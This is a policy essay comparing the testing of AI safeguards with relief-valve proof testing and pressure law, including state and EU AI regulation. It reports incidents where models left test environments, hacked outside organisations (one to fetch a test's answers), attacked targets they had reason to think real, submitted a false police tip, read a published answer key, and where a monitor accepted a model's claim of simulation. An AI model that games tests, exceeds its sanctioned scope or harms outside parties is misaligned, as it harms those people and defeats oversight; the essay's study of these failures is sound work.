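The comparison is weaker on intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the detection software, and investigators could find it and hold the company responsible. A language model can learn to recognise tests from its training, without a developer writing any code for that purpose. There may be no single piece of code to remove, and the developer may not know how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. But the remedy that worked for cars, measuring them in ordinary use, has a counterpart in AI.

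### Whether separate classifiers and real traffic solve the problem

A separate classifier reads text and returns a score, and it has no apparent reason to perform better during a test, so test recognition may matter only for the main model. This is a good argument for relying on classifiers as well as on refusal training, but the classifier is often not fully separate from the main model. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues built starts with a probe that reads the main model's internal activity, and the probe supplies 55% of the final score when the second stage also runs. If that activity differs between tests and real use, the probe's readings may differ too.

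A fully separate classifier can produce the same misleading result without recognising that it is being tested. Developers train these classifiers largely on requests written by other models. If testers also use models to write their requests, the classifier will perform best on those and may do worse on the clumsy, misspelt messages of real people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve their classifiers.

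Testers can also draw their cases from real traffic. Li and colleagues describe a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2025, in which testers take a real conversation, remove the last reply and let the new model write its own. The user's messages are real, but the earlier replies still come from another model. Even when Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages, the model family behind the original replies affected how much the conversation seemed like a test.

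The larger difficulty is that real traffic contains few dangerous requests. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a dangerous request, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one. The tester could sample conversations that the classifier flagged, but that would leave out the dangerous requests it missed. A sample of last month's traffic would also leave out any attacks developed since then.

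For misuse, testers can avoid much of this problem by attacking the live service. A paid attacker who uses an ordinary account sends the same kind of messages as a criminal, so the model has little basis for telling them apart. Anthropic opened a programme of this kind when it restored Fable 5, inviting security researchers to submit jailbreaks of the released model. Such a programme addresses both adaptive attackers and test recognition if the participants are skilled enough and the company does not treat their accounts differently.

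Proof-testing works less well for AI agents that might misbehave on their own initiative. To find out whether an agent would delete a company's records, or whether a monitor would catch it, the tester has to give the agent the chance to do so. Using the real records would be unsafe, so the tester builds a copy, and the agent may recognise the test from any detail the copy gets wrong.

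## Failures and accidents caused by testing

A tester may build a copy of a company's records for an AI agent to attack. If the copy is still connected to the real records, the test may cause the damage it was meant to prevent. Plant owners have long faced a similar risk, because testing a safety function can leave it in a worse state than before.

### How a test can disable a working valve

Testing a relief valve can introduce faults, and a bench test cannot detect those introduced after it. If the valve rolls around in a truck on its way to or from the test stand, its disc and stem can become misaligned, making it leak or stick. A mechanic can fit the wrong part. When staff pressure-test the vessel itself, they sometimes clamp the relief valve shut with a device called a gag, and the valve cannot open if they forget to remove it. The valve also cannot relieve pressure if someone leaves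 the isolating valve beneath it closed.

Suppose a fraction *ε* of tests leave the valve unable to act, and nobody notices until the next test. The valve is then out of action for the whole interval after those tests, which adds *ε* to the average probability of failure on demand:

PFDavg ≈ *λT*/2 + *ε*

The table uses the failure rate of Savannah River's failure-prone valves (0.0176 a year) and an illustrative assumption that one test in 200 disables the valve.

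| Test interval | No test errors | One test in 200 disables the valve | Same, with a second check that catches nine errors in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 years | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 1 year | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 1 month | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

With monthly tests, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the testing. For an owner who tests yearly, adding the second check lowers PFDavg about as much as doubling the test frequency, and probably costs much less.

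Some plants keep running while the valve is away for testing. If each test leaves the equipment unprotected for a time *τ*, this adds *τ*/*T* to the fraction of time without protection, and that term grows as tests become more frequent. The total, *λT*/2 + *τ*/*T*, is smallest when *T* = √(2*τ*/*λ*). For the same valves and a four-hour gap, the best interval is about 12 weeks, and testing more often would increase the risk.

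### The test lever at Buncefield

Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, petrol was flowing by pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The tank's level gauge stuck at about 3 a.m., so staff saw no change while the tank kept filling. A separate high-level switch should have cut off the flow but failed to. Petrol ran over the top for more than twenty minutes, and the vapour exploded just after 6 a.m. The explosion and fire injured 43 people and destroyed much of the depot, but killed nobody.

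The high-level switch on the petrol tank at the Buncefield depot had a lever that let staff imitate a full tank and check that the switch responded. After a test, staff had to return the lever to its working position and padlock it there. Without the padlock, the lever could drop to a position in which rising petrol would not trip the switch. *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), the British regulators' account, found that the supplier had not explained this to the depot's operator or to the contractor who installed and maintained the switch. The contractor's staff thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and did not fit it. A test therefore left the switch unable to work, although the testers had reason to think it was sound.

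There is little doubt about the switch's role, but the regulators did not treat the lever as the only cause. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned from maintenance at the end of August, and nobody had properly established why. The regulators also criticised the depot's management, the pressure on its supervisors and the lack of information about incoming fuel. The separate Major Incident Investigation Board could not at first explain why the explosion was so violent, and it identified likely ignition points but did not prove which one was responsible.

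### The closed valves at Three Mile Island

The evidence that a test played a part is weaker in the other famous case, the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. Three emergency pumps started, but a closed valve in each of the two emergency lines blocked the water. An operator discovered the closed valves eight minutes later and opened them.

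Staff had closed both valves on 26 March, 42 hours before the accident, for a routine test of the emergency pumps. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny could not establish why they were closed on the 28th. It considered three explanations likely: staff never reopened them after the test, somebody later closed them by mistake from outside the control room, or the operators closed them by mistake in the first moments of the accident. Lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and the commission could not say why the operators missed the other.

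Retellings often present the forgotten valves as the cause of the accident. The commission concluded that the eight minutes without emergency water had no significant effect on the outcome, though they added to the confusion. The damage to the reactor came from a relief valve that opened correctly and then stuck open for more than two hours, while the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The commission blamed their actions for turning a minor fault into a serious accident, and blamed poor training, unclear procedures and the control room's design for those actions. (A relief valve that stays open is usually a safe failure, but here it drained the water that cooled the reactor.)

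Three Mile Island is therefore good evidence that a plant can enter an emergency with a safety function disabled without anyone knowing, but only suggestive evidence that a test was the cause.

### AI tests with the safeguards off

AI developers deliberately switch safeguards off for some tests to learn how much damage a model could do. These tests measure the model's abilities and are not proof tests of the safeguards, but they resemble work on a vessel whose relief valve has been removed. Savannah River's staff release the pressure before they remove a valve. The equivalent precaution for AI is a sealed test environment, which then becomes the main protection and needs testing itself.

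On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had left such an environment during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and run the test without its usual classifiers. Although the environment gave them no direct internet access, the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers from its database. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's team also noticed the unusual activity. In a later technical report, OpenAI concluded that the protections it uses in production would have identified the incident as unsafe.

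The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes tests in which prompts told Claude models that they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the environments, had left the connection open. In six of 141,006 test runs, models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In the worst case, they reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. The earliest of these runs dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

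An acceptance test would probably have found the open connection. Before the first run, somebody could have tried to load a harmless web page from each test machine and called off the run if the page loaded. Anthropic listed careful checks of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

Anthropic's first search for past failures had incomplete test coverage. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigator, the company found a set that the search had missed. That set included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

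In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models had written that they believed their targets were simulated. By September, it thought the models had also shown biased reasoning and recklessness. When researchers edited the record of one run to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection made the attacks possible, but a sealed environment would have hidden this problem with the models. Missing safeguards also contributed. Anthropic found that the hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

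Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in a hacking test, as it usually did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, with its hacking safeguards disabled, went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, the institute counted 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models and found no resulting harm. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default. Checking for an open connection would not have helped, because the testers already knew the connection was open.

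### A false murder tip

Tests unrelated to hacking can also cause harm. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for submitting information about an unsolved murder, which the model filled in as if it were a possible witness. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions banned destructive submissions and several other actions but "did not rule out form submissions".

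The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after that call, describes this case and others from testing and internal use, some of which involved American government websites. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the hacking incidents. It has nevertheless switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

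More testing causes more of this kind of harm. If somebody disables a valve during a test, the next test is another chance to leave it working, so *ε* stays the same however often the owner tests. But a later test can't undo a false tip to the police, and a developer that runs ten times as many tests on live websites should expect about ten times as many accidents.

### Test items that leak

A test can also make later tests less accurate. If its harmful requests end up in a model's training data together with the correct refusals, the model may learn to refuse those requests without getting better at refusing others. Suppose a model misses 4% of harmful requests, but half of a 1,000-item test has leaked and the model now refuses every leaked item. The tester will find about 20 misses instead of 40 and report a miss rate of 2%. If the whole test has leaked, the tester will find no misses,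 even though the model still misses 4% of new harmful requests.

Test items can leak when somebody publishes them or when the developer trains on logs that include test traffic. Anthropic's misconfigured training-data filters show how the second can happen despite precautions. A model may also find the answers during the test. ComplexDiscovery describes how Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 read a published answer key instead of solving the task, because the test environment allowed access to the site that held the key.

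Anthropic published the transcript of Mythos 5's most worrying run so that other researchers could study it, and has added a similar exercise to its pre-release tests. Later models may be trained on that transcript and recognise the exercise. Publication was still reasonable, since outsiders could not otherwise check Anthropic's account, but the company now needs unpublished variants of the exercise.

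Leakage could spoil even the simple test that uses an invented germ. If the main model learns from old test logs that questions about the germ lead to a refusal, it may refuse them without the classifier. The tester would then record a pass even if the classifier was off.

The tester can detect leakage by comparing results on published and secret items. In the example above, a model that misses none of 500 published items but 20 of 500 secret ones has almost certainly learned the published set. Secret items can't be reused indefinitely, however, because each use puts them into the service's logs. A tester who has 3,000 secret items and sends 100 new ones a day will run out in a month. It makes sense to use published items for the daily check that a classifier is connected, and save the secret ones for the less frequent test of how well it works.

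### What it takes to control a bypass

A bypass is any arrangement that stops a safety function from acting, such as a closed isolating valve or a setting that turns off a classifier. Every bypass needs a record with a named approver and an end date, as do the exemptions on a list of traffic paths. The record should also name the protection that replaces the disabled function. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that protection was the sealed environment, and someone should have had to show that it was sealed before anyone disabled the safeguards.

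Software can enforce an exemption's end date automatically, which a relief valve cannot do. Suppose a team turns off a classifier on one path for a monthly test and forgets to restore it one time in 200. If the classifier stays off until the next test, it is out of action for an average of 44 hours a year. If the exemption expires after 24 hours, the average falls to about an hour and a half. The drawback is that the expiry will occasionally interrupt an experiment.

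A second person should then confirm that the safeguard works again. This adds little if both people share a false belief. At Buncefield, a colleague who also thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering would have approved the switch. The check should therefore exercise the safeguard, for example by sending a request that it has to block. An AI monitor can also make the same mistake as the model it checks. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

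Live monitoring limits the damage when a bypass goes wrong. Anthropic has deployed a classifier that watches for models trying to leave a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is also a safeguard that can fail unnoticed, so it needs testing too.

These controls slow research. OpenAI accepted strict limits on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that reassigned teams at Anthropic had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work. Cutting off internet access also makes a test less realistic, which may help a model recognise that it is being tested and so make a good result less informative.

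Tests cause failures and accidents mainly when they switch something off or touch outside systems. An as-found test of a classifier does neither, so *τ* is zero and a developer can run it every day with little risk. Developers should test a model without its safeguards only as often as they need to answer the question, and a developer with limited staff would do better to check the environment before each of these tests than to run more of them.

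## Who checks AI safeguards, and what happens when a check is missed or failed

The three American state laws on advanced AI, in California, New York and Illinois, do not require a developer to test its classifiers unless it promised those tests in its own published plans. The laws set deadlines for documents and for reports of serious incidents. European law gives a regulator stronger powers, including the power to have a model withdrawn from sale, but lets the regulator decide when to use them.

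### How AI laws compare with pressure law

The three state laws cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

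New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 with nearly the same duties. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly independent audit from 2028.

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work.

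The table compares these rules with the five features that make pressure law effective.

| Feature | California | New York | Illinois | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list of safeguards | None required | None required | None required | A report on each model covers the safeguards for each systemic risk |
| Stated frequency | Yearly review of the framework | Yearly review of the framework | Yearly review and yearly audit | Framework assessment at least yearly, model evaluations at trigger points |
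| Qualified examiner | None required | None required | Independent auditor of compliance | The regulator can evaluate a model itself |
| Dated report | With each new or substantially modified model | With each new or substantially modified model | The same, plus a published audit report | Model Report to the regulator |
| Loss of permission to operate | None | Only without a current disclosure statement | Only without a current disclosure statement | The regulator can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

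The EU's Model Report comes closest to the list of devices in a British written scheme. According to the law firm Kennedys, the report must show which safety and security measures are in place for each systemic risk. A list arranged by risk can still miss a traffic path. For example, it could correctly include a biological classifier that screens the public app without showing that the classifier is off for contractors.

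The code also requires assessments both on a schedule and in response to events. According to the law firm Kennedys, a developer must assess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework is no longer adequate. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, describes a full risk assessment before a model goes on sale and again before each update of the Model Report. A classifier that had been off for months would presumably trigger a new assessment, but only after someone discovered that it was off.

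New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement listing the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. As written, these rules could therefore cause a developer to lose its permission to operate because it left out contact details, but not because its model lacked a classifier.

New York nearly adopted a stronger condition. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have barred developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature replaced it with a text modelled on California's.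 The objection is partly fair, because a developer can't easily tell in advance what a court will find unreasonable. An expiry date like the one in British pressure law would be much more specific.

### Testing, publishing, reporting and auditing

Suppose a developer discovers, as Anthropic did, that its biological classifier has been off for one group of users for eleven months, and nobody seems to have been hurt. A duty to test the safeguard could have exposed the fault in the first week, while the duties in the state laws would have done much less.

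The developer meets its duty to publish by posting a framework on its website. The framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess whether its safeguards work, but the laws don't set how often these assessments must happen.

*Reporting.* California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The term covers four kinds of event:

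- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

Switching off a classifier by mistake fits none of these, so the developer would probably not have to report it. By contrast, a British examiner must tell the authority about a boiler that poses imminent danger, even if it has not yet hurt anyone.

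All three states can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. If the developer promised in its framework to screen all traffic, eleven months without a classifier would probably be a violation. If it promised only "appropriate safeguards", a violation would be much harder to prove. A developer that writes a vague framework is therefore less likely to be fined than one that commits to weekly tests.

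The auditor in Illinois checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. If the framework promises a monthly test of each classifier, a competent auditor will ask for twelve results for each one. If it promises no tests, the auditor can recommend them only as an improvement. In Britain, a competent person has to certify that the written scheme is suitable before anyone relies on it, but nobody has to certify an AI framework.

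Vietnam's AI law comes closest to imposing a duty to test. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), it requires independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. This requirement suits AI better than a fixed schedule alone, since most faults arise from changes. But it might not have found the contractor gap, which existed from the start on an overlooked path.

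### The price of a missed or failed check

An Illinois developer that skips its yearly audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Only the attorney general can bring the case. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, and one with $50 billion does so in about ten minutes. The penalty for operating without a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day. In Britain, an owner who misses a boiler examination loses the use of the boiler until it is examined.

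A bad audit result has no automatic consequence. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the attorney general may seek a fine if the report reveals a violation. Publication may matter more than the fine, because customers and insurers can read the report. Cooley warns clients that audit findings could become evidence in lawsuits and advises them to review the role of legal privilege. This legal risk gives developers a reason to prefer auditors who write cautiously.

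The EU's penalties are larger. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days of revenue), whichever is higher. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office, which regulates these models, has also been able to demand access to a model, order safeguards, or ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

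The AI Office calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission, and expects to use its formal powers where talks are not enough. Starting with talks makes sense when a judgement about risk is disputed, but less sense when a test is overdue. If an official has to open a case, hear the developer and justify a recall, they will rarely act on a test that is a week late. British law avoids this problem because the permission expires without an official having to decide anything.

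The EU could get closer to that without a new law. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer may offer commitments during talks about a systemic risk, and that the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer under investigation could offer to test every traffic path weekly and close any path whose test was overdue. If the Commission made that commitment binding, it would work much like a written scheme, though only for that developer.

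### What developers promise voluntarily

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps to developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and whom they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those meant to keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with help from third parties.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards after release.
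5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and show the reasoning to outsiders.

A developer that followed all five steps would have much of what a British written scheme contains. The second step provides the list and the fourth provides a schedule, though the institute lets the developer choose the interval. The fifth step differs more from British practice, because the developer approves its own plan and outsiders only criticise it.

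Developers' own frameworks concentrate on a different test, which is whether a model is capable enough to need particular safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. Anthropic set capability thresholds and the safeguards a model had to have once it reached each one. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. Google DeepMind used "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and models that pursue goals of their own.

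Nine of the twelve policies covered how often the company would evaluate its models, but these evaluations mainly measure whether a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Plant engineers similarly recalculate how much pressure a vessel could produce so they can choose the right size of relief valve, but they still have to test the valve.

Nine policies also had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Companies can change these commitments. In November 2026, The Next Web reported on a public statement whose organisers criticised Anthropic for its decision that February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

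In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

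The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best available practice was 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that vague phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its commitments, and an auditor in Illinois will have the same difficulty.

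The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it has written, so a score of 34% doesn't show how often a company's safeguards fail. Scoring also involved subjective judgement, according to the study. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote it, also led the work that supplied the benchmark. But a missing commitment to internal audit is easy to verify, and it matters because regular testing depends on someone whose job is to notice that a test is overdue.

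### When a company stops itself

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause is a sacrifice, since new models bring in customers, and it shows that a developer can stop releasing models before a regulator requires it to.

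The pause nevertheless differs from the expiry of a boiler's permission to run. An overdue examination stops a boiler that is already running, but the pause applies only to new models and leaves those on sale in service. Anthropic also decides for itself when its filters have improved enough, whereas a boiler's owner needs a new examination by a competent person. The pause binds only Anthropic, so if customers move to a rival with weaker filters, the public may end up less safe and Anthropic will face growing pressure to resume.

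A self-imposed stop also has advantages. Anthropic could act on a worry about its filters without proving anything to an official or waiting for a missed deadline. A rule about overdue tests would not stop a developer whose tests were up to date but measured the wrong thing.

The American government's June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 had a different weakness, because it came with almost no warning. A statutory stop works better if the developer knows in advance what will trigger and end it.

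### Who should examine AI safeguards

British pressure law is only a partial precedent for outside inspection of AI, although advocates of such inspection often point to older industries. The law accepts in-house examiners if they are independent of the operators and can stop the equipment. At Savannah River, too, the site's own shop tests the relief valves.

There are good reasons to let AI developers do the same for routine tests. Their staff understand the software, can test every path daily and don't have to send secrets outside the company. The main weakness is that in-house examiners may lack authority. An examiner who finds a fault just before a launch needs the power to delay it, and a manager who can't overrule that decision may still decide on the examiner's next promotion. The low scores for internal audit suggest that many developers have yet to set up even the in-house version.

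Outsiders are more useful for checking what insiders take for granted, such as the contractor platforms that Anthropic left out of its first risk report. An outsider could have asked for a list of everyone who had access to the models and compared it with the list of screened paths. Outside auditors often check only a sample, which would be a mistake here. If two of 40 paths have no classifier and an auditor tests five at random, the chance of finding at least one of the two is only 24%. Each path takes two or three requests to check, so the auditor can test all 40.

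#### Qualifications

One person rarely has all the skills needed to check AI safeguards, which include tracing how traffic reaches a model, judging whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous, and understanding how attackers work. Illinois therefore sensibly applies its requirement to the auditing firm, which must have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. But no established exam tests that expertise, and a firm could meet the requirement without ever having found a disabled safeguard.

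A practical test would be better evidence. A regulator could build a copy of an AI service, disable some of its safeguards and count how many of the faults a candidate firm finds. A firm that finds ten out of ten has shown, at 95% confidence, only that it detects at least 74% of such faults. Finding 30 out of 30 would raise that figure to about 90%. The regulator would need new faults for each candidate, or firms would learn the answers from one another.

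#### Payment

Under SB 315, the developer pays the auditor but may not make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to a more lenient one the next year.

The state could instead assign the auditor and bill the developer. Illinois and New York already divide the cost of administering their laws among large developers, so a levy would have precedent. But a state office with little technical knowledge might choose badly. Government institutes avoid the payment problem because taxpayers fund them, but they depend on developers' permission, which developers can withdraw.

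#### Access

Illinois gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are reasonable, since a list of unscreened paths would help an attacker. It is unclear whether "materials" include a working login, which matters because documents alone might not have led an auditor to Anthropic's contractor gap.

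An examiner who tests safeguards as users encounter them needs the list of paths and exemptions, an ordinary account on each path, and a count of the answers leaving the computers that run the models. The examiner also needs a version of the model without the safeguards, for comparison, to measure how well they resist attack. The EU's AI Office can request access to a model for evaluation, which comes closer to meeting these needs than a right to read documents.

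*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would go further than any state. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, large developers would need a yearly independent audit, and the largest, roughly five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation for ongoing assessment. If that organisation could lose its licence for careless work, it would have a reason to report findings its client dislikes.

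### Whether the law should fix test intervals

The case for a mandatory test interval starts with the fact that AI safeguards, like relief valves, can fail without anyone noticing. While nothing seems wrong, a developer will usually treat a product launch as more urgent than a test. A legal deadline makes the test urgent too, and because it also applies to competitors, a careful developer isn't alone in paying for tests. Voluntary disclosure has achieved little so far. According to The Next Web, no rival has followed Anthropic in publishing such a gap.

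Critics can reply that the tests are immature, since testers have no agreed scale for resistance to jailbreaks. A law that required a particular test might make a poor test hard to replace, and a pass would give the public false confidence. Qualified examiners are also scarce. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, but only from 2030, so that an auditing industry could grow first. The final law does not require audits.

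Even a sound test can become a box-ticking exercise. If the law requires monthly tests, a developer may run only one a month even though it could easily run one a day. The developer may also tune its classifier to the required questions.

The cost to small firms is a weaker objection to the current laws because their main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the Illinois act, so the largest developers evidently consider a yearly audit bearable. However, a small company that fine-tunes an open model can badly weaken the model's refusals without noticing, and these laws would not require the company to test for that.

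Rules can also become outdated, because developers can update a model several times a year, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute. A commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu recommended reviewing the EU's code at regular intervals, such as every two years. That is fast for a regulator, but a model could change several times between reviews. American process safety law avoids this problem by requiring "good engineering practices" and letting engineers update the codes. The same wording in an AI law would achieve little today, because AI has no established code on how often to test a safeguard.

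These objections are strong against requiring long expert attacks at fixed intervals, because the attacks take weeks and their results vary with the attacker's skill and may be out of date after the next update. It is better to run those tests after specific events, such as the arrival of a new model or a newly published jailbreak. The objections are much weaker against regularly checking that a classifier is switched on, which takes little effort, gives a clear result and doesn't depend on any theory of jailbreaks. A law could reasonably require this check every week on every path, and suspend any path that has no passing result from the past seven days. Suspending one path would be easier to enforce than recalling a whole model, because the other paths would stay open.

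Suspension would still need an exception, because a hospital that relies on the model should not lose it immediately when the testing software breaks down. British law allows one postponement if the examiner agrees in writing and the authority is notified. An AI law could allow a few days on similar terms.

The seven-day interval is a guess, because nobody has published records of how often AI safeguards fail unnoticed. The incident reports that the states collect will not provide this data, because their definition of an incident excludes safeguard failures that caused no harm. If developers had to report every failed check confidentially, along with the date of the last pass, regulators could estimate failure rates within a year or two and base the interval on those estimates.
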